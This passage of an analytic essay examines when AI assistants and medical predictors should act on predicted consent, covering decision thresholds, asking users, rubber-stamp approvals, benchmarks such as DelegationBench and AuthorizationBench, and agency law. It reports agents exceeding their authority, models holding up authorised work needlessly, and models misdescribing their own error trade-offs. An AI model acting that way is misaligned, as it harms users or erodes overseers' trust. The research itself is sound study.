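Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would search the patient's messages for statements close in meaning to "I want to be kept alive" and to its opposite. Her relatives and doctors would then see her exact words on each side, with dates and sources, and make the decision themselves. The system would have only an advisory role, finding evidence without predicting anything. Marchegiani allows that a predictor might be more accurate than the retriever, but thinks it would probably have to be much more accurate to justify the loss of transparency.

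The dilemma leaves out cases where the evidence is many weak clues. Suppose S's writing contains five independent remarks, each twice as likely to come from someone who would refuse the feeding as from someone who would want it. If the chances were even beforehand, one remark would raise the chance of refusal to 67%, and all five would raise it to 97%. No single remark would settle the matter, and her relatives might not realise how strong the five were together. A predictor could be useful here, as long as it didn't treat five remarks from the same bad week as independent.

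The retriever could also mislead people. If a patient had said forty times that she would refuse treatment and three times that she would accept it, showing the three closest statements on each side would make her look undecided. The retriever would need to report how many statements it had found on each side as well as quote them. It also exposes more of the patient's private life than a prediction does, including messages that other people sent her in confidence.

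Many of Marchegiani's criticisms apply to models that are further trained on the patient's writing, a process that loses the dates and context. A system could instead retrieve the relevant messages, show them to the family, and then give a prediction based on them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to earlier critics, describes a similar system. Its predictor might cite an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Relatives would have to check that the email existed and that the predictor had interpreted it correctly, but they could then give it weight whether or not they trusted the model.

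### When someone has to guess

Much of Earp and colleagues' defence is that, if somebody has to decide anyway, a prediction should be judged by whether it is better than the guess that would replace it. Some critics want certainty that a predictor's answer matches the patient's wishes, which amounts to setting the act threshold at 1. Earp and colleagues reply that no relative could meet that standard, because nobody can ask the patient, often no record settles the matter, and even a patient who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before.

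The comparison also weakens the objection to statistics, because a relative's guess may be no more personal than a statistical prediction. A husband who thinks that nobody would want to live like that would say the same even if his wife did want to. He is relying on a base rate, and probably a less accurate one than a survey would give him.

However, Earp and colleagues overestimate the advantage. They suggest that a predictor with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates, but that figure, taken from Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations, is normalised accuracy. In the revised study, raw accuracy with interviews alone was about 69%, close to the 68% for surrogates, although the questions were very different.

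How accurate a predictor has to be depends on its role. Earp and colleagues think one no more accurate than relatives could still help someone like Mr T, who has none. They also report Biller-Andorno and colleagues' view that a predictor used to challenge relatives or settle their disputes should be demonstrably more accurate than they are. S's husband and parents disagree, so the higher standard would apply to her case. For now, Earp and colleagues want hospitals to use such a system only to support decisions, and to let families ignore it. That would give relatives some protection against the pressure Starke and Jox describe, though a family that had seen a confident prediction might find it hard to forget.

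This defence applies only when somebody has to choose and cannot ask. The court in the gatecrasher case can dismiss the claim, and the organiser loses no more than the price of a ticket. Similarly, an assistant can leave an old folder where it is, so the user loses little if it insists on evidence about that particular folder. But the assistant should submit the visa application due at midnight, even if its only evidence is the statistic that most people with the user's nationality and booking need the visa, because she could miss her trip if it does nothing.

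## Asking the person before acting

S's doctors cannot ask her what she wants, but an assistant can usually ask its user. It then has three options: act, refrain or ask. Asking takes the user's time, interrupts her and may delay the task. Let *k* be the loss from these effects, on the same scale as the losses from the two errors, and assume for now that the user answers truthfully and the assistant does what she wants.

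With a truthful answer the assistant makes no error, so asking costs *k* whatever she replies. As before, acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)L_F and refraining has an expected loss of *p*L_M. Acting is better than asking when (1 − *p*)L_F is less than *k*, and refraining is better than asking when *p*L_M is less than *k*. The assistant should therefore

- act without asking if *p* > 1 − *k*/L_F,
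- refrain without asking if *p* < *k*/L_M, and
- ask if *p* lies between these bounds.

Suppose asking the person carries a loss of 1, acting on an endorsement they don't hold a loss of 20, and failing to act on one they do hold a loss of 5. An assistant that could not ask would need to be 80% confident of the person's endorsement to act. One that can ask should act above 95%, refrain below 20% and ask in between. At 80% confidence, acting and refraining each have an expected loss of 4, so asking reduces the expected loss by 3.

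The table shows how the bounds move with the stakes when a question always costs 1.

| Loss from a false attribution | Loss from a missed endorsement | Threshold if the assistant cannot ask | Refrain without asking below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.20 | 0.999 |

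The first three rows have the same ratio of losses, so the threshold for an assistant that cannot ask stays at 0.80. But the range in which it should ask grows with the stakes, because a question is the same burden on the person whether the folder holds old menus or a thesis. In the first row, so little is at stake that asking is never worth that burden.

Asking is worthwhile only if *k* is less than L_F × L_M / (L_F + L_M), which is the expected loss at the two-option threshold and the most that an answer can be expected to prevent. In the main example, this limit is 4. If *k* is higher, the assistant should not ask, and should act only when the predicted probability of endorsement is above 80%.

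The folder takes eight hours to rebuild and five minutes to delete by hand. If answering a question takes the user half a minute, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence that the user would endorse the deletion is between 10% and 99.9%. If it could not ask, it would delete the folder at 99% confidence or higher and otherwise leave it alone. Being able to ask therefore replaces some deletions, as well as some cases where it would have left the folder in place.

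Asking matters even more if acting without permission is wrong in itself. When an assistant cannot ask, this wrong, *w*, rules out acting at every level of confidence only if it is as large as the loss from a missed endorsement. When the assistant can ask, *w* only has to be as large as the burden of asking, *k*. Borrowing a flatmate's bicycle without permission may be a very small wrong if she would have agreed, but it can still outweigh the ten seconds it takes to knock on her door.

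### An early assistant that could ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability and the possible benefits and harms of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to correct.

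Horvitz derives the same two-option threshold for the choice between acting and doing nothing. He also recommends that designers consider the harm of "potentially bothering a user needlessly". If the user ignored a question, LookOut's animated character apologised and disappeared, but it waited longer when the program estimated that she probably wanted help. She could still start the program by clicking an icon, so little was lost if it failed to predict her endorsement.

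LookOut could also do less than the full task. If it could not work out which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week. Similarly, an assistant that is unsure whether to delete a folder can archive it, which may be better than deleting it or asking. LookOut could act on fairly weak evidence because the worst it could do was open a calendar nobody wanted. Under the same rule, an agent that can delete a database should ask far more often.

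### When failing to check is itself wrong

Under the three-option rule, skipping the question is a bad bet. Tom Dougherty, who holds that consent requires communication, further argues that not asking can be wrong even when the guess turns out to be right. His *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* (2018) defends rules that prohibit sex with someone who has not expressed consent in words or behaviour. More than 1,400 American universities had such rules when he wrote.

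In his example, A and B are both willing to have sex, but they are nervous and inexperienced, and neither communicates this. B thinks A is probably willing but isn't sure. B is embarrassed to ask, assumes that A would refuse if unwilling, and goes ahead. Under the universities' rules, B has committed an offence. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan, who thinks that consent is an inner choice, objects that the sex was consensual, so such rules punish morally innocent people.

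Dougherty answers that everyone has a "Duty of Due Diligence" to take adequate measures to find out whether a partner is willing. If only a clear expression from A would have given B adequate evidence, and B went ahead without one, B failed in that duty, however A felt. This holds even if consent is a private attitude, because B still had to find out whether A had it. Dougherty adds that the penalty should be proportionate to this wrong, and that a university could directly prohibit the failure to investigate.

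Dougherty is writing about sex, and it would be unreasonable to demand the same care from someone borrowing a mug. But the idea affects how a developer should count an agent's errors. Suppose an agent deletes ten old credentials files without asking or looking for other copies, and eight turn out to be useless. A developer who looked only at results would count two mistakes and give the agent credit for eight lucky guesses, while one who looked at diligence would count ten mistakes. The three-option rule is consistent with Dougherty's view here, since it judges a choice by what the agent had reason to believe at the time.

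The two may disagree when asking has a higher expected loss than acting. At 97% confidence in the main example, the expected loss from deleting the folder is 0.6 and the loss from asking is 1, so the assistant should not ask. Dougherty's duty doesn't obviously require a question either, though someone might argue that she is owed one because the folder is hers. The duty calls for adequate measures, and he accepts that evidence can be adequate without a clear expression. For a duplicate file, comparing the two copies byte by byte is probably diligent enough.

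### Asking patients in advance

Someone could have asked S what she wanted before she collapsed. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that decisions based on what a patient deliberately said in advance respect her autonomy better than decisions based on even a highly accurate prediction, partly because an advance directive is direct evidence of a preference she formed. Like Annoni, they also regard writing a directive as an act of self-determination, which a prediction is not.

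Most people who are asked in advance will never need their answers. Suppose one healthy 26-year-old in 200 will ever need a decision about life support made for them. Doctors would then have to hold 200 conversations, on average, to get one useful answer. If one patient in ten will lose the ability to decide after a risky operation, they would need only 10. Funer and Hempeler report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when key decisions arise. Asking on admission would therefore often be worthwhile, if the patient can still answer.

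Many patients never write a directive, and existing directives are often too vague to settle the decision at hand. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put more effort into tools that help people write and revise directives, and to use predictors only for patients who left none. That order seems right, although it doesn't help S.

### How often to interrupt a long task

An assistant may take thirty steps to plan a trip, and a user who has to approve each one gains little from it. One participant in a study of agents said that if she had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for a compromise between checking every step and checking only the final result.

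Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. With a check only at the end, early mistakes therefore take the most time to correct. The researchers then built a model that estimates how long the user would spend on each part of this process and places checks to minimize the average time for the whole task, with more checks for less reliable steps.

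In a test, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and almost nothing when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

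This probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. The researchers put a mistake into every pair of trials they compared, but at the accuracy they assumed for each step, nearly a third of tasks would have none. In those tasks the extra checks only take up time. If an agent got 99% of steps right, 89% of twelve-step tasks would have no mistake, and the case for stopping midway to save time would be much weaker.

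The model also counts time as the only drawback. Redoing a step can correct a shopping basket, but not an email already sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions should include other drawbacks, and perhaps require a check before any high-stakes act, however accurate the agent is.

### Approvals that nobody reads

A user who gets forty requests a day may start approving them without reading them. The three-option rule then overstates the value of asking, because it assumes a truthful answer. Let *h* be the share of requests that she approves without reading. If the assistant asks, it still takes an act she does not endorse with probability (1 − *p*)*h*, so the expected loss from asking rises from *k* to *k* + (1 − *p*)*h*L_F. The table uses the main example, with losses of 20 and 5 and a loss of 1 from asking.

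| Share of requests approved unread (*h*) | Refrain without asking below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If she approves half of all requests unread, an assistant that is 50% confident should leave the folder alone, because a question would be too likely to get a careless yes. Once she approves three-quarters of them unread, asking is never worth it, and the threshold for acting is again 0.80, as it was with only two options.

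High stakes make the problem worse. If a wrong deletion has a loss of 1,000, the rule requires an assistant that is 99.5% confident to ask. But the user would say yes to 199 of every 200 such questions, and she would probably have stopped reading them before the exception came.

Zhou and colleagues also worry that if developers advertise an agent's benchmark scores and it does worse on real tasks, users may trust it too much and check less often or not at all. Their experiment didn't test this. They expect that as agents improve, checks will catch fewer mistakes and will mainly serve to keep users from becoming complacent.

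Making the act reversible helps more than asking better questions. If the assistant moves the folder to the trash and tells the user, wrongly attributing endorsement to the user has a loss of only 2, and the assistant can act without asking at 50% confidence. It can then save its questions for irreversible acts and state the reason for its doubt in each one. "This is the only copy. Delete it?" is harder to approve by reflex than "Continue?", and it comes closer to the plain description a person needs in order to endorse the act.

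Careless approval also affects who is responsible for a mistake. On Bolinger's account, saying yes moves the risk of error to the person who says it. A company could therefore ask about everything, collect thousands of clicks, and shift responsibility to its users without preventing many mistakes. But Bolinger also requires that people be able to avoid saying yes without undue burden. Someone who must read forty messages a day to avoid approving a bad deletion arguably faces an undue burden, so her click should shift little responsibility to her.

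### One person and several agents

The burden of a question also depends on what else the person is doing. A developer may be running several coding agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two agents have stopped with questions. One needs to know which time zone to use in a report of each day's sales. The other, which is writing the checkout page for a shop, needs to know whether a customer may use a coupon on top of a loyalty discount. One agent has to wait while the developer answers the other.

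Wang and colleagues model a group of agents that all put their questions to one person. In each period, an agent can search records for a missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and keep working while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model has separate penalties for interrupting her, using her time to get an answer, searching, and leaving a task unfinished.

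Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user's email contains the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. After enough failed searches, the agent should stop and ask the user.

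An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking a question before it gets stuck, because the person may answer while it works. If the agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question. For example, an assistant that has to submit a visa application by midnight should ask about it in the morning, while it gathers the documents and before the user boards her plane.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that ranks each task's question separately is always best, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average loss was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average loss in a small test with real language-model agents.

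These results assume that the person's answers are always right and that the system already knows the costs and the chances of finding an answer. They also concern missing facts rather than missing permission. An agent may find the right time zone in old reports, but searching the person's email gives it only evidence that she would approve of a deletion, unless she gave permission in one of the messages.

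The acceptable error rate rises when the person's attention is scarce. In the main example, asking a question counts as a loss of 1, so the assistant should act without asking only if the chance that the person wouldn't endorse the act is at most 5%. If three other agents are waiting and the real loss from a question is 3, the limit rises to 15%. The assistant could therefore be right to delete a folder without asking on a busy afternoon, even if it should ask first on a quiet one.

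A system that asks before acting also needs a policy for when the person doesn't answer. LookOut did nothing, which suited a program that offered to open a calendar but would not suit one that handles visa deadlines. It is usually better to do whatever leaves the person most able to decide later. Heitzig and Potham (2026) formalise this idea mathematically in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their agent favours situations in which people could achieve a wide range of possible goals, without forming beliefs about what they actually want. They argue that such an agent would communicate well and avoid irreversible changes, but the argument is theoretical and covers only simplified situations. An agent with no beliefs about what its user wants may also be bad at deciding which folders to tidy.

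### What current agents do

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether language models act and ask at the right times. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and one proposed act, such as moving a thumbnail to the trash. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled every scenario, and ten models answered each one five times.

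The middle columns of the table compare the models with the majority of the students. The last two columns show how often the models asked in 48 of the scenarios, first when they judged a proposed act and then when they had to carry out the task with simulated tools.

| Model | Acted where the students would not | Held back where the students would act | Asked when judging | Asked when using tools |
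|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
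| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The models differed much more in how often they acted too readily (20% to 59%) than in how often they held back needlessly (19% to 29%). The students would have acted in 69 of the 149 scenarios on which at least two of them agreed. At that base rate, the students would not have taken between about 25% and 48% of the models' actions. Real tasks may have a very different base rate.

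Across those 149 scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would wrongly act about 28 fewer times than GPT-5.6 Sol and needlessly hold back about 7 more times. Sol would therefore be the better choice only if needlessly holding back were more than four times as bad as wrongly acting.

#### Stakes and reversibility

The scenarios include 48 pairs that differ in a single feature. The models acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the act was irreversible, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were higher. Whether the user had asked for the act mattered most. When the user's instruction no longer covered the act, every model acted at least 78 points less often, while the share of students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%.

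The effects of stakes and reversibility are less certain than these figures suggest. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs testing them also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Counting only the remaining pairs lowered the measured effect of higher stakes from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

A model can also agree with the students often without adjusting to what is at stake. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with them most, in 73.4% of cases, but did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes. Pochampally wrote a simple program that looked for risky words and phrases suggesting missing information. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Overall agreement is therefore a poor test for an assistant that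 must delete old menus freely and old theses almost never.

#### Asking less when using tools

Every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself. The most cautious judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its runs with tools. The models could always ask in those runs, and the prompt described how.

Little of the fall probably came from the models choosing safer acts of their own and so having less to ask about. Two reviewers judged that about 95% of the sampled calls to the proposed tools carried out the intended act. But with tools, the models also did not see the proposed act, answered in a different format and read nothing about permission, so Pochampally cannot tell which difference made them ask less. The result does show that a developer can't use an agent's answers about hypothetical cases to estimate how often it will check with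 its user.

When a model asked, the sandbox always replied with a plain go-ahead. The model then acted after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but after only 33% of questions about timing and 65% of questions that offered alternatives. A badly framed question therefore interrupts the user twice.

#### Three students as the standard

The students often disagreed. All three gave the same label in only 79 scenarios, and in 7 they gave three different ones. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two students agreed, the third gave the same label between 74% and 80% of the time, depending on the student. The best model's 73.4% is therefore close to what another student would have scored.

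The results also depended on which student was the standard. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student 78% of the time and with another 53%. The models ranked in roughly the same order whichever student was used, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single error rate. The students also judged what an instruction permits in general, so a particular user might be happy with an act the students would have checked first. In that case, a model that went ahead would not have misjudged what the user endorsed.

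#### Acting beyond authority

Pochampally also summarises AuthorizationBench, an anonymous 2026 paper that turned 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. Four models, tested in several configurations, acted outside their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents that asked the user before acting overstepped less often, although they may also have been more cautious in other ways. Because the tasks came from known failures, these rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

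Models in other tests were too cautious. When models judged proposed acts in SteerBench-Work, which Pochampally also describes, they held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. This may be another case of models being more careful when judging an act than when carrying one out.

Written rules helped a great deal. When a policy listed the acts that needed permission, the three models Pochampally tested made the right choice between 97% and 100% of the time, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code stayed within its limits when the prompt stated them. But a written policy covers only the acts its author thought of, and few people would think to include a rule about a file such as .env.old.

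## Who may set the acceptable error rate

An assistant with an act threshold of 80% treats a false attribution as four times as bad as a missed endorsement. Tests of its accuracy can't show that four is the right number, because that depends on how much each mistake matters. Rudner (1953) made the same point about science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

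Some philosophers objected that scientists only need to report how probable a hypothesis is, and can let others decide whether that is probable enough. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which takes another decision about how much evidence is enough. This reply is not very convincing, since a person can give a best estimate without accepting it outright. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

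The objection has some force for a hospital predictor, which could report a 92% chance that S would refuse the feeding and leave the decision to her doctors. But an assistant that deletes files has to act on its predictions, so it deletes at some level of confidence, whether or not anyone chose that level. A developer who picks 95% because statisticians often use it has decided that wrongly deleting a file is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping it. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

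### Thresholds the person chooses

The person whose endorsement is being predicted has the best claim to set the acceptable error rate, because she bears most of the losses, but others often set it for her. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes programs that estimate the chance that a spot on a scan is cancer and recommend further tests above a cut-off, such as 80%. Programmers often choose the cut-off, and the doctor sees neither the cut-off nor the probability. An 80% cut-off makes sense only if an unnecessary procedure is four times as bad as a missed cancer, and few patients would agree that it is.

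The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her colleagues want the threshold to depend on the patient's own values. The patient would answer a short questionnaire before the scan. It might ask whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour or risk missing a cancerous one. The threshold might be 90% for a patient who dreads needless treatment and much lower for one who dreads a missed cancer. In focus groups at Stanford and Washington University, patients preferred to have a doctor who knew both the probability and their values make the recommendation. They did not want software to apply a threshold without a doctor, even one based on their own values.

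A questionnaire like this gives only a rough answer. A patient who says she would rather risk the surgery thinks a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary operation, but her answer doesn't show how much worse. Her threshold for surgery is a 33% chance of cancer if she thinks a missed cancer is twice as bad, and 2% if she thinks it is fifty times as bad.

Users of software agents can instead say how far an agent may go on its own. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between preparing material, suggesting a change and carrying it out. A programmer might let an agent edit test code freely but want to review changes to the application itself. In a study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after an agent departed once from a participant's preferred level of independence, even if the result was correct. Returning to that level did not always restore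 trust. Participants reacted to scenarios rather than months of real use, but the results suggest that people mind an agent overstepping even when it does no other harm.

An agent may be able to learn such preferences without asking about them. In *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models played users with different preferences, including how often they wanted the agent to confirm its actions, and revealed these preferences only through their behavior. Agents that took the preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience. However, language models also gave the scores, and Oh and colleagues found that such judges were fairly insensitive to whether an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

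A user who asks for fewer questions hasn't said what error rate she would accept. If she tells her assistant to stop asking about every folder, she may want it to delete more of them or to leave more of them alone. She has to say whether she would rather it mistakenly delete a folder or mistakenly keep one.

A standing instruction can set the acceptable error rate without any numbers. "If you aren't sure, archive it" has the assistant archive doubtful folders, and "never delete anything outside my downloads" rules out deletions elsewhere, however confident the assistant is. The drawback is that the user writes the instruction before seeing the cases it will cover.

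### Relatives who decide for a patient

S can't set a threshold, so her husband or parents might set one for her. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor if it would make surrogates more accurate. One woman who had made decisions for her husband called it a "road map", and another thought it might reassure surrogates that they were not alone.

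Of the 26 surrogates, 24 also thought that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor. They argued that surrogates are responsible for the decision and so should have the authority to choose how to make it. Some also feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care if surrogates could not overrule it. The sample was small, and clinicians recruited the participants from four urban hospitals, so the proportions may not hold for surrogates in general.

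In earlier surveys, by contrast, most patients put getting the treatment they would have chosen ahead of sparing their families stress. Howard and colleagues infer that, if a predictor made decisions more accurate, most patients would want doctors to use it even against their surrogates' wishes. Several of the surrogates based their decisions on what they thought was best for the patient, regardless of what she would have chosen, so her own view of the two mistakes might not have affected the threshold.

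Surrogates also have something to lose. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which a third of the people who made decisions for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. A mother who could never forgive herself for stopping her daughter's feeding too early may demand much more certainty than her daughter would have wanted. The mother's distress matters, but doctors should count it separately from her daughter's losses, because they are no longer using substituted judgement if they add the two together.

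Howard and colleagues suggest a compromise in which doctors follow the prediction unless the surrogate objects. This relieves relatives who have no idea what the patient wanted. Relatives who are confident can still overrule the predictor, but they are often wrong, even after decades with the patient. The compromise also fails when relatives disagree. If S's husband thinks 60% is enough and her parents want 95%, they will still disagree about whether to act on a prediction of 80%.

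### Trade-offs already inside a model

A developer sets an error rate even without writing one down, because a trained model already tends toward some kinds of mistakes over others. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, developed a way to measure this tendency. They gave a model a patient's details and asked how likely a disease was. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated which penalties for errors and deferrals would best explain its choices.

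The three choices correspond to acting, refraining and asking, so their expected losses have the same form as an assistant's. The loss from a false alarm (*c*_FP) replaces the loss from a false attribution, and the loss from a missed disease (*c*_FN) replaces the loss from a missed endorsement. The method assumes that the model usually picks the choice with the lowest expected loss but sometimes picks another, with the probability of each choice proportional to *e* raised to minus its expected loss.

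Only the ratios between the error penalties are meaningful. Suppose a model gives a disease a 20% probability and scores diagnosing it and ruling it out equally. Then 0.8 × *c*_FP equals 0.2 × *c*_FN, so a missed disease counts as four times as bad as a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of simplified diagnosis. They asked the models how much weight they gave to each kind of error, and the answers were a poor guide to their decisions. Depending on the model, its general description of its weighting matched between 24% and 58% of its decisions. The weightings calculated by the researchers matched 61% to 82%, but these had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the models' decisions. Still, a developer who wants to know which errors an assistant treats as worse should not rely on asking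 it.

The trade-offs also changed with the prompt. In some settings the models deferred almost every decision, but they deferred less often when the prompt included a probability, even one the same model had supplied earlier. A developer who adds a confidence figure to an assistant's instructions might therefore make it act more often without meaning to.

Models only partly followed instructions about how much worse one kind of error is than another. Their choices usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. The choices moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, in 25% with minimal effort, and even more often for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may follow such instructions better. For now, a user who tells her assistant that a wrong deletion is twenty times as bad as a wrongly kept file can't assume that it will act accordingly.

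It is safer for the model to estimate only the probability and for ordinary software to compare that estimate with the user's threshold. The estimate still has to be calibrated, but the trade-off no longer depends on the wording of a prompt. The user can also see and change the threshold, whereas neither she nor the developer can see a preference the model learned in training.

Someone still has to choose the acceptable error rate for users who never open the settings, and the company's losses from errors differ from theirs. Suppose a user loses 20 when the assistant wrongly assumes she would endorse an action, and 5 when it fails to take an action she would have endorsed. The assistant should then act only if the probability that she would endorse the action is above 80%. If the company compensates her fully for wrong acts but loses only 1 in goodwill when the assistant does too little,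 its own threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If few users complain and the company expects to pay only 2 for each wrong act, its threshold falls to 67%. Rules on who pays for an assistant's mistakes therefore affect its error rate.

### What an agent may infer from instructions

Human agents have long had to guess what the people they act for would want, and the law has rules about when they may act on the guess. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main American rules. The Restatement summarizes case law, and courts often follow it. Under its rules, an agent has actual authority to act for another person, called the principal, if it reasonably believes, "in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent", that the principal wishes it to act in that way. The belief must rest on something the principal said or did.

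A statistical prediction can justify a belief about what a person wants even if she hasn't expressed that wish. If 97% of users delete old installation files, an assistant may reasonably believe that a new user wants hers deleted, but she has done nothing to convey this. If she asks for a tidy-up, her request gives the assistant some authority, and the assistant can use the 97% figure to infer what she probably meant.

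An instruction also covers whatever is necessary or incidental to carrying it out. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy fuel at the sender's expense. In another, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract, but not one in which Paul also gives up his right to sue the seller for bullying him at school. In a similar real case, a court held that a man's tax and estate lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

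Neither source gives a percentage. The test of authority is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood, given everything the agent knew, including any special meaning the principal gives to her words. Like Dougherty's duty of due diligence, this test depends on what the agent knew when it acted. An agent can therefore be wrong about the principal's wishes and still have had authority, in which case the principal normally bears the consequences. An agent that exceeds its authority breaches a duty to the principal and would normally be liable for the loss. Even then, the principal may be bound to an outsider, such as a shop, if her own words or conduct gave the outsider good reason to believe that the agent had authority.

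The rules of agency law apply to software only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot legally be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The analogy can show what a careful assistant ought to do, but it cannot determine whether the user or the company pays when the assistant deletes the wrong folder.

### Acting without any instructions

A closer parallel to acting on predicted endorsement is acting for someone without being asked. A pipe bursts in a flat while its owner is abroad, and a neighbour calls a plumber. Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*, cover such cases. The neighbour must act as the owner's interests require, in view of her "real or presumed will". He must also tell her as soon as he can, and wait for her decision unless waiting is dangerous.

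The code divides the costs according to how good the neighbour's guess was:

- If stepping in matched the owner's interests and her real or presumed will, he can claim his expenses from her.
- If it did not, she only has to return whatever she gained, unless she approves of what he did afterwards.
- If he should have realised that she would object, he must pay for any damage that results, even if he did the work carefully.
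- If he was trying to avert a danger to her, he is liable only for gross negligence or deliberate harm.

These rules roughly follow the reasoning behind the act threshold. They excuse more mistakes in emergencies, when doing nothing could cause serious harm, and they require asking when it is safe to ask. They also discourage people from acting on weak guesses, since someone who guesses wrong may have to pay the cost himself. In Gesetze Bayern's *Keine Geschäftsführung ohne Auftrag bei aufwendiger Operation eines Hundes* (2020), a decision about an expensive operation on a dog, the court held that a person who wants repayment must first find out what the owner wants.

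Teaching material from the University of Göttingen gives priority to an expressed wish, but equates the "presumed will" of a man too drunk to express one with his objective interest. This nearly assumes he wants what a sensible person would want, so a man with unusual wishes gets little protection unless he has made them known. Austria relies even less on guessing what a person wants. According to the University of Graz, anyone who wants to manage another person's affairs for her benefit should get her consent first, and without it can recover costs only if the benefit was clear and overwhelming.

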